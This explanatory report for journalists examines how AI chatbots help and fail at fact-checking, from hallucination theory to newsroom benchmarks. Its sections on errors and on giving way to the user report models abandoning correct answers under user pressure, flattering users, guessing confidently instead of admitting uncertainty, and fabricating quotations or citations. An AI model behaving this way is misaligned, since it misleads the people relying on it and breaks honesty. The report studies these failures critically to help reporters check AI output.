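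Some fact-checkers have built chatbots that answer from a limited collection of documents. Factly, an Indian fact-checking organisation, based one on a database of government press releases. Its founder, Rakesh Dubbudu, said that restricting the material had largely solved the problem of hallucinations, according to Poynter (2024). He advised other organisations to start with their own archives, which he said would avoid copyright trouble and leave "no question of hallucination". Poynter's report gives no test results to support this. Restricting the collection removes many bad sources and makes answers easier to check, but an LLM can still misread a good document or add analysis that isn't in it.

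A chatbot's usefulness also depends on the collection it draws from. A government press release proves that the government announced something, which may be all a reporter needs. But a chatbot that answers only from the transit agency's press releases would repeat, accurately and with links, the account of the tram that the reporter has to test. A fact-checker's archive is more independent but covers only what the organisation has already investigated. When Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, reviewed his organisation's past fact-checks, he found that the vast majority had involved "brand new information" from experts and comparisons between sources. An archive chatbot is most useful for repeated claims and for background.

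Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, runs a chatbot called Fátima that answers questions from the public. It is also developing a newsroom tool, Busca Fatos, to check live coverage and provide context during an event.

### Working across languages

Machine translation appeals to reporters because they can find out whether a document matters before paying someone to translate it properly. The survey above found that more than half of fact-checking organisations already use AI for translation, yet 36.5% named poor support for languages other than English as an obstacle to using AI. The same newsroom can report both, because a tool may translate a Portuguese news article well but mistranslate slang in a voice message.

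Full Fact had to do a lot of work to make its software useful in Arabic. Fact-checkers from the region labelled examples and reviewed the output, so that the models could identify claims in regional dialects as well as in Modern Standard Arabic. Full Fact stresses that political nuance and cultural context affect what an Arabic claim means. In the pilot, Arabic-speaking fact-checkers found the adapted tools useful. The results do not include a comparison of how many claims the software missed in each dialect, and a newsroom in Morocco or Iraq would want that comparison before depending on the software.

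An AI system can translate a text well and still misunderstand its context. One fact-checker told Bozkurt and colleagues that the AI systems on social media platforms "only get programmed sort of in one part of the world" and misinterpret questions from elsewhere. A reporter who can't read the original would have trouble noticing such mistakes.

### Questions the reporter did not think to ask

The strongest case for AI as a checker, rather than a search or translation aid, involves a mistake by professional journalists at PolitiFact. In November 2025 they reviewed Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, and questioned its unsourced statement that "Physics is traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony." PolitiFact wrote that this appeared to be wrong because the prize for physiology or medicine had come first in recent years.

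Mike Caulfield, who has spent about fifteen years teaching students to check facts, wanted to use the sentence as an example of an AI error, as he describes in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*. He assumed that PolitiFact was right but wanted to know what kind of error Grokipedia had made, so he entered the sentence into Deep Background, a 3,500-word set of instructions that he runs on a paid version of Claude. The first answer was that Grokipedia was correct, with a link to the programme of the 2024 ceremony. Caulfield opened the programme, and it seemed to confirm the answer.

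Caulfield then ran a second round, which the instructions intend as a stress test of the first answer. It mostly found more support, but it also identified a possible source of confusion, which is that the Nobel institutions announce the prizes in one order and present them in another. For the third round, he entered PolitiFact's version as a competing claim. The system found that medicine comes first in the week of announcements, while physics comes first at the ceremony, where the order follows Alfred Nobel's will. The sentence was about the ceremony, but PolitiFact had checked the order of the announcements.

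The ceremony programme gave no times, and Caulfield was about to contradict a respected fact-checking organisation, so he asked for a video of the ceremony. He used an AI feature on YouTube to find the moment of each award, watched them in sequence and saw that physics came first. PolitiFact then did further research, confirmed the order with staff at the Nobel Foundation and updated its article.

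Caulfield thinks the original mistake came from a common habit of deciding what a claim means, then searching for the document that would settle it and finding one that fits that reading. Someone who takes the sentence to be about announcements will search for the announcement schedule, which will seem to prove it wrong. An AI system can help if it examines the wording afresh. In Caulfield's second example, a social media post about the ancient walls of Benin, a reader might check only whether the walls are the largest archaeological site of their kind, but the AI also pointed out that the picture was wrong.

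The tram reporter could make the same mistake. The memo describes a failed "safety test", and the reporter may assume that the tram had to pass this test before carrying passengers. If it was an early trial in which engineers expected failures, the story changes a great deal. A chatbot given the memo could raise that possibility without access to the test log.

The Nobel case shows that an AI system with good instructions and a skilled user can find an error that professionals missed, and the reason for it. The result is unusually secure, because the video and the Nobel Foundation both confirmed it. But one success doesn't show how often the method works. Caulfield wrote about this session because it was interesting, and a reader can't tell how many others produced nothing or wrongly contradicted a correct article. To find out, someone would have to run the same instructions on a large set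 of published statements, some right and some wrong, and count the misses and false alarms. The evidence was also on the open web, which is seldom true of a new lead. Caulfield also did much of the work himself. He opened the links, decided to test the opposing claim and insisted on seeing the video. He also rejected one part of the system's explanation, that each institution announces its prizes on its own schedule.

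Caulfield argues that reporters need a paid AI service, though he thinks the choice between the main ones hardly matters. He compares a reporter without one to a reporter in 2005 who didn't pay for internet access. When he put the Nobel sentence into the free version of Google's AI Mode, it confused the two orders, just as PolitiFact had. The paid version, at about $20 a month and with its slower "thinking" setting on, gave the correct answer and a useful link, but didn't explain the confusion. One sentence is weak evidence of how much the two versions usually differ, and the models behind both have since changed. His advice is still reasonable for most newsrooms, since $20 is less than the cost of an hour of a reporter's time in many countries. Journalists who have tried only a free chatbot may also have a poor idea of what the better systems can do.

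### Outlets without fact-checkers

A local newspaper with no fact-checker could benefit from AI that catches some of the errors that would otherwise reach print, even if it doesn't match Der Spiegel's fact-checking department. AI may add the most at such newspapers, but the evidence so far consists of hopes and individual accounts.

Cifliku and Heuer (2026), in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, interviewed 21 local journalists in Germany. The journalists used AI mainly for help with text and rarely for work with data. They thought it could also assist with fact-checking, verifying content and investigations, and could free time for in-depth research by taking over repetitive tasks. The researchers had shown them videos of two prototypes to prompt ideas about future tools, so these answers describe what the journalists would like to have. Interviews can't show whether such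 tools would reduce errors in their newspapers.

Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi of the Colonist Report, a small Nigerian outlet, told the Reuters Institute's conference that AI had allowed her team to expand its investigative work despite limited resources, particularly in data analysis. She warned against giving it "100% trust". In rural areas and developing countries, reliable government data is often scarce or hard to obtain, and an AI system can't supply records that nobody has collected or released. Small outlets that cover these places therefore get the least help from AI on the stories that only they are likely to report. Kevin-Alerechi advises their journalists to go into the field.

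## What kinds of error do AI systems make, and why?

A false statement from an AI system can come from its training or from how it handled the documents it was given. Training matters most when a chatbot answers without searching. A tool that works from documents produces fewer fabrications, but it can still present a senator's opinion as a fact or cite a page that doesn't contain the claim.

### Guessing at rare facts

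Developers first train an LLM on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next in a text, and training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. To write an answer, the system picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the tram reporter asks a chatbot without web search when the emergency brake failed its test. Answers to such questions usually contain a date, so the model can produce a plausible date even if its training text never mentioned the test.

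In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

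The authors don't think that next-word prediction is the real cause, since people also speak one word at a time. They argue instead that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a mixture of statements, half true and half false, that someone sorts using the probabilities the model gives them. The share of errors in the model's own writing then has a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

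For a birthday, the second term is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to its likelier statements and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. So if 10% of the statements are misclassified, at least about 20% of what the model writes about birthdays will be wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. Models can also repeat the many errors that real training text contains.

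A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only learn the ones in its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts a pretrained model gets wrong should be at least as large as the share that appears only once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess those. Einstein's birthday appears in so many texts that LLMs seldom get it wrong.

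*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, describes the link between rarity and fabrication as well established. It also found that models respond to non-existent concepts much as they do to rare ones. This is a problem for reporters, because the people and events in a lead are usually obscure. A chatbot without web search is very unreliable on someone like a middle manager at a transit agency whose name appeared once in a staff newsletter.

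Some errors come from how a model processes text, not from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. LLMs process text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. A web search wouldn't have helped with this error, but a later model from the same company, DeepSeek-R1, got the right answer by spelling the word out first.

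### Why chatbots seldom answer "I don't know"

The lower limit on errors applies to models straight after pretraining and doesn't mean that a finished chatbot must make things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know". Such a system would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to a reporter.

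Developers train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. This helps with some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but can also encourage guessing. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. The LLM then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so an LLM can score higher by inventing a plausible answer than by saying it doesn't know. The paper adds that the problem gets worse when another LLM grades the answers.

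Tests of AI models also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 questions correctly on a 100-question test. On the other 40, the first model replies "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets ten right. The second model scores higher, 70 to 60, although it gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none. A developer that wants to lead the rankings therefore has a reason to train models to guess.

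The authors' remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the test instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If the probability that an answer is correct is p, the expected score for giving it is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

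This is 0 at p = 0.9, so answering pays only above 90% confidence. At 95% the expected score is 0.5, and at 80% it is −1. In the test above, the model that guessed would now score 70 − (30 × 9) = −200, while the cautious one would keep its 60 points. (With t = 0.75, the penalty should be 3 points. The paper gives it as 2, which appears to be a slip.)

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to use this rule. They think adding a few hallucination tests wouldn't be enough, because a cautious model would still score worse on all the others. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

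The rule is also useful for newsroom tasks, which call for different thresholds. A reporter looking for leads in 4,000 pages may want to see any passage with a one-in-five chance of being relevant, because a useless one takes only a minute to read. A statement about to go into print needs a much higher threshold.

Putting a threshold in a prompt is weak protection, however. The model would have to estimate its own chance of being right, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate it. A model that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time would keep answering and lose an average of 2 points per question. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays even when told to answer only if it knew. The proposal is more promising as a way to change what developers reward in training.

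### Invention, conflation and stale information

An invention is a detail that comes from no source, like the dissertation titles. Kalai's dissertation, from Carnegie Mellon University in 2001, was *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. ChatGPT gave the right university, but the wrong year, 2002, and a title about "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave Harvard and 2005, which anyone who had seen Kalai's CV would notice was wrong. ChatGPT's answer is more dangerous because it is nearly right. In the tram story, a chatbot would make a similar error if it put the manager in the correct department but made up the job title.

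Conflation joins two true things into one false statement. Caulfield describes an AI-generated search summary of the season two finale of *Lost* that included scenes from the show's final episode. The free chatbot that mixed up the two Nobel Prize orders made the same kind of mistake, as had PolitiFact. Even a careful reporter can miss a conflation because each part is correct by itself. If car 8 had a brake test on 12 March and car 7 failed one on 19 March, a tool might report that car 7 failed on 12 March. A reporter who searches the records for the car, the date and the failure separately will find all three, and will discover the error only by looking for a single record that contains them together.

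AI systems can give information that was once true but is now out of date. For example, a regulator might have shortened the permitted stopping distance for trams after the model's training ended. A chatbot that gives the old limit could make a failed braking test look like a pass. Web search helps if it finds the new rule and ranks it above older pages. But news articles from before the change stay online, usually without a note that they are out of date, and an AI summary may leave out their dates.

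### Errors in reading documents

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* shows what can go wrong when the system has the relevant documents. Nick Hagar, Wilma Agustianto and Nicholas Diakopoulos collected 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, about as many as a reporter might gather for a small or medium-sized investigation. The collection contained 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. The researchers wrote five queries, ranging from a broad request for the dominant arguments for a ban to a narrow request for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with specific testimony and page numbers.

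Researchers put queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. Each tool worked with 10, 100 and then 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted only 100. One of the researchers checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence. Twelve responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination.

| Tool | How it used the documents | Responses with a hallucination | Average number in those responses |
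|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Retrieved passages | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini | Took in every document at once | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | Retrieved passages and cited them | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 |

The paper gives "4 of 10" for Gemini and "6 of 15" for ChatGPT, but it appears to have swapped them, since ChatGPT gave only ten responses. Both rates are 40% either way. The corrected counts imply 36 hallucinations in total, which matches the paper's figure of 14% for the five that the researcher rated "alarming". Half of the hallucinations were "moderate", meaning clearly false but plausible.

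Most of the errors were overinterpretation, including attribution drift. A senator's opinion from a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and concerns quoted in a news article appeared without attribution. Sometimes a tool hedged with a phrase such as "is seen as", but a reporter needs to know who sees it that way.

The tools also described sources in ways that the documents didn't support. They called one article "written for a general audience" and a legal filing "intended for legal practitioners", although neither text mentioned its audience. The same kind of error could be more serious with a leak. If a tool summarises the tram memo as "an official internal safety document", it presents the memo as authentic without any check, and a reporter who reads only the summary may forget that the newsroom has just a photocopy.

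In another response, ChatGPT described the possible ban as a reciprocal response by American lawmakers to Chinese policy. The document it cited was real but did not contain this claim. A link like this can be worse than no link because it makes the claim look already checked.

The tools sometimes made things up. Several hallucinations contained fabricated quotations, and one misstated what an acronym stood for. A fabricated quotation is among the worst errors a newspaper can publish, so reporters still have to check every quotation against the original document.

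The percentages are less reliable than the descriptions of the errors. The study covered one topic, and a single annotator decided what counted as a hallucination. OpenAI and Google have also replaced the models since the tests in July and August 2025. NotebookLM's advantage could partly be luck. If all three tools were equally prone to error and the responses were independent, NotebookLM would still have two or fewer of the 12 faulty responses about 7% of the time. The researchers call their findings directional.

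### Giving way to the user

A chatbot can also give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user disagrees. UNESCO and University College London tested this for a report on AI and climate science, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026), a reprint of a UN News story, describes how the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by offering fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some models endorsed false claims, for example that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

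Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement.

Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the UNESCO report names only two of the 15 models and gives no results for individual models. Illingworth therefore ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false climate claims and the same kinds of pressure. None of the chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, in four of them after the user said they were a climate scientist.

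Only 27 conversations are weak evidence about any one product, but they suggest that models differ a good deal. Both tests also used a subject with a great deal of accurate material in the training text. A model has much less to support a correct answer about an obscure local event, and it may give in more easily.

The tendency to agree with users extends beyond factual questions. A study in *Science*, described by Science Media Centre Spain, found that 11 LLMs from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic frequently flattered users, and that this could make people less self-critical. Training on human preferences probably contributes, if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

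This makes "Are you sure?" a poor test for a reporter, because the chatbot may change an answer that was right. The risk is greater when the reporter already believes the story. Suppose the tool rates the brake claim as inconclusive, and the reporter replies that a very credible engineer has confirmed it. If the tool then agrees that the brake failed, it has only repeated the caller's claim, but the reporter may count it as a second confirmation. If the reporter uploads the test log instead, the tool has new evidence and should reconsider. To get a second opinion, the reporter can ask the question neutrally in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer or what they believe.

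### Caulfield's objection to the word "hallucination"

Caulfield thinks that calling every AI error a hallucination makes people worse at finding the truth. Once they use the word, they feel they have explained the error and stop investigating. In his experience, most errors by AI tools that search the web come from combining search results badly or relying on the wrong sources, and a person can often work out what happened.

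One of Caulfield's examples is Grokipedia, which repeated easily debunked claims about researcher Renee DiResta's work. The claims seem to have come from material that politicians had entered into congressional proceedings. Entering a social media rumour into the proceedings can make it look like an official record. A reporter who dismissed the claims as a hallucination would miss the congressional material, which could also mislead other tools and reporters. Caulfield calls an error a hallucination only after ruling out other explanations. False material also reaches AI tools because propagandists plant it on the web.

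The TikTok study gives him some support. The researchers began with an existing classification of hallucinations, but almost everything they found fell under "miscellaneous". They had to describe new types, including attribution drift, before the results were of much use to a newsroom.

But some errors can't be traced to any document. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person, there was probably no misleading web page behind them. The quickest way to expose such a guess is to ask the question several times and see whether the answers differ. Caulfield's view that most errors have understandable origins also rests on his own experience, mainly with search tools, and he gives no count. Explanations worked out after an error can also be wrong.

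Tracing an error to its origin takes time, and a reporter on deadline may only need to know that a statement has no support and must be cut. Finding the origin is worthwhile when the error recurs, when several tools make it, or when the story depends on the claim. "Hallucination" is still a useful name for a plausible but unsupported statement, as long as nobody treats it as an explanation of the error.

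### What retrieval and citations can fix

Retrieval reduces the need to guess at rare facts, because the system can look them up. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations. They also warn that when a search finds no clear answer, a model that has learned to guess will still tend to guess. Citations don't prevent an error by themselves, but they give the reporter a way to find it. Their effects vary by type of error:

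| Error | Effect of retrieval | Use of a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Less likely if the search finds the fact | A missing citation is a warning |
| Conflation | Still possible, especially between similar documents | The reporter can check whether one document contains the whole statement |
| Attribution drift | Still common | The original passage shows who made the claim |
| Unsupported description of a source | Still common | The reporter can look for the description in the document |
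| Stale information | Less likely if newer pages rank first | The reporter can check the page's date |
| Link that doesn't support the statement | Still possible | Only reading the page reveals the error |
| Giving way to the user | Still possible | The page stays the same even if the chatbot changes its answer |

The TikTok study suggests that retrieval alone may not be enough. ChatGPT retrieved passages and Gemini took in all the documents, yet 40% of each tool's responses contained a hallucination. The researchers credit NotebookLM's better result to its combination of retrieval and explicit citations, but they couldn't test this separately because the tools also differed in other ways. Giving a tool fewer documents didn't solve the problem either. One query asked the tools to compare a Supreme Court decision with a Washington Post article, both of which were in every collection. ChatGPT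 and Gemini hallucinated on it even with only ten documents.

A system can only choose good citations if it can tell whether a passage supports a statement. In the UNESCO tests, the strongest models correctly judged whether evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim only 71% to 77% of the time. A system that misjudges this can put a real link next to a statement that the linked source doesn't support.

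Finally, a tool can give an accurate, well-cited answer to the wrong question. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. If the tram reporter asks about "the brake", the tool might correctly quote and link to a certificate for the parking brake.

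## How often do AI systems judge a claim correctly?

Accuracy depends heavily on the claim, the model and what counts as an error. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI systems answered correctly from about 20% to more than 95% of the time. They generally did best on events already in the news and on claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. None of these tests used an unreported lead like the tram memo, so the figures are only a rough guide to how the systems would handle one.

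### The newest models

Most published tests cover models that their developers have since replaced. An exception is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), in which Google researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models could not use web search or other tools.

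The questions come in 136 groups of four. Each group has one original question and three variants, which might use different names, a different order of clauses or a slightly different picture. The researchers put every question to each model six times. They report the share of individual answers that were correct, which is the usual measure. They also report a much stricter one, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

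If a model answers the same question six times and is correct five times, an answer picked at random has a 5/6 chance, or 83%, of being correct. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers, and only five of them leave out the wrong one, so the chance that all four are correct is 5/15, or 33%. The researchers multiply the results for the four questions in a group to get the group's score.

| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 answers correct |
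|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Asking a chatbot the same question several times can expose a guess, but it would reveal few of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors because the model usually repeated them. It answered 97.5% of the questions correctly on all four attempts, almost the same as its score for single answers. Asking variants of a question revealed more. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a group of four variants, it usually got only one variant wrong and answered the other three correctly on every attempt. A reporter may therefore learn more by rewording a question than by repeating it, although the variants in the test often changed more than the wording.

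The scores are weak evidence of how well the models check facts, because most wrong answers (73%) came from misreading pictures and the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that earlier models got wrong. Errors more relevant to newsrooms made up 8% of wrong answers. In these, the model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle without noticing that the question had changed a key detail.

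Verification also requires a model to read documents faithfully. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard of hallucination rates, which measure how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a document. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that on the leaderboard for 22 October 2026, the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newsrooms therefore can't assume that a newer model will summarise documents more accurately.

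### Voting rules and propaganda

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact's AI benchmark, examines whether chatbots give the same answer from one day to the next. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, and fact-checkers assessed the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive civic questions.

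The errors often involved rules that had changed or that differed between places. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current. Others gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. An answer could also be wrong one day and right the next, which Full Fact describes as a confidence problem. A reporter who asked on one day would have little reason to ask again on the next. Twenty-two questions are too few for a precise error rate, but asking them daily revealed an inconsistency that asking them once would not have.

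The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, tested six models on questions about voting in the United States. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (September 2026) found that 12% of the answers could seriously mislead a voter. Another 16% were accurate but left out something important, such as a deadline. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models did so between 61% and 66% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November. Electoral authorities publish all of this information, so the questions were easier to research than most leads.

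In July 2026, NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, ran a test closer to fact-checking. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put these 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

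NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked foreign propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Answers that did only some of this counted as muddled. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added a caution in the sixth paragraph.

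To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page repeated it. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports 12 failures in 180 chatbot answers (7%) and 18 in 120 searches (15%). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links, although Google's summaries were mostly right. This is good evidence that a chatbot is a reasonable place to start checking a widespread rumour.

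Every story in the test was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The test measured how often chatbots failed to reject false stories, but not how often they wrongly rejected true ones. NewsGuard had also fact-checked all 15 stories. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That is a fair point about ordinary users, but a reporter's questions about a new lead will usually be even rarer.

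Caulfield told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look again at the evidence and sources and summarise them. Unlike "Are you sure?", this request doesn't suggest that the first answer was wrong.

### Tests from 2025

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest tests of AI answers about news, though the models it tested are now out of date. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Of all the answers, 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, including hallucinated or outdated information.

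These journalists knew the subjects well, though their employers had a stake in how AI assistants treat the news. The study measured the quality of whole answers, so an assistant could be marked down for a bad source even if the fact was correct. That is reasonable, because a reporter needs both a correct fact and a good source.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well AI search tools identify the source of a news excerpt. ChatGPT Search got 28% of 200 queries completely right and 57% completely wrong, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Perplexity did best, but was wrong 37% of the time. The article says these numbers have not improved, but its evidence is a 2026 study that used different questions. Checking whether the tools have improved would require repeating the Tow Center's queries.

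### The PolitiFact test and macro F1

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran the PolitiFact test mentioned earlier on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, using 6,137 claims. Those models are also out of date, but the study is still worth examining closely because it concludes that models need better evidence more than better reasoning, and a newsroom might build a checking tool on that basis.

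Each model received a claim and the name of the person or account that made it. It then either chose one of PolitiFact's six labels or answered that there was not enough information. The labels are true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, and "pants on fire", which means false and ridiculous.

The researchers scored the models mainly with macro F1, a measure that gives every label equal weight. For each label, they first calculated precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct. Recall is the share of the claims with that label that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

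F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels. In a simpler test with 80 false claims, 10 half-true ones and 10 true ones, a system that labels everything false would be right 80% of the time. For the label "false", its precision would be 0.8 and its recall 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.89. It would never find a half-true or true claim, so it would score 0 on both labels. Its macro F1 would be (0.89 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 0.30, which reflects its uselessness much better than 80% does.

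On the PolitiFact claims, choosing among the six labels at random would give a macro F1 of about 0.16. The table shows how some of the models scored by themselves and with six article summaries from a database that the researchers had built:

| Model | By itself | With the database |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
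| DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Without search or the database, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32, so the weakest did no better than chance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but didn't help Google's, which rarely cited a web page. The database raised macro F1 by an average of 233%.

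### What was in the database

The database held 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, including the article about each claim in the test. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For each claim, the system retrieved the summaries with the most similar embeddings, and the matching one was among the top six 98% of the time. The model therefore usually only had to identify the summary about the same claim and copy its verdict.

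DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because the summaries given to the models included verdicts, which left little to reason about. A stronger test would remove the verdicts and conclusions, so that the models had to judge the evidence. To imitate a new lead, the researchers would also have to remove the matching article and everything published after the claim.

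The score of 0.76 for GPT-4o Search has a similar problem. The model linked directly to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its answers, so in many cases it was probably also repeating an existing judgement.

Finding an earlier verdict is still useful for repeated claims, and the results are encouraging even with models from early 2025. But suppose a newsroom's archive contains a 2019 fact-check that rated a rumour about a different tram's brakes as false. A search for the new claim could easily rank that fact-check first, and a model that has mostly seen matching articles might copy the old verdict.

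The researchers also checked whether models abstained when the matching summary was missing. It was missing for only about 3% of claims, so the evidence is limited, but the models did badly. They often gave a verdict without the relevant article, and sometimes answered "not enough information" when they had it. A newsroom checking a new lead will always lack the matching article.

### Claims that nobody has checked

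A study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers suggests that existing fact-checks help AI models recognise false stories. Abu-Fadel reports that, among false stories in public circulation, models rejected 93% of those that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. Some of the difference may arise because fact-checkers choose what to check and may prefer claims with clearer evidence.

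Mirac Suzgun and James Zou tested six chatbots on very recent events for Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). On each of 14 days in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions about details in that day's BBC articles, such as figures, places and named sources. They asked the chatbots 2,100 questions in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly and Grok 4 answered 95.0% correctly. Accuracy was 16% to 17% lower in a parallel test without multiple-choice options.

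More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbots found nothing relevant or answered from a different source on a similar subject. When they found the right article, they almost always answered correctly. Average accuracy was 79.3% for the Hindi questions and about 90% for the other languages. The chatbots could read Hindi well, but they often failed to find the Hindi article and used an English one. For example, one chatbot said that 10% of merchant sailors are Indian, a figure from an English-language industry site, but the BBC's Hindi article had reported 7%.

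The researchers also changed one detail in some of the questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 55% of these questions correctly, although it pointed out 80% of the false premises. Developers have since released newer models, which may cope better. Reporters should still be careful, because leads often contain small errors, such as a date that a caller has misremembered.

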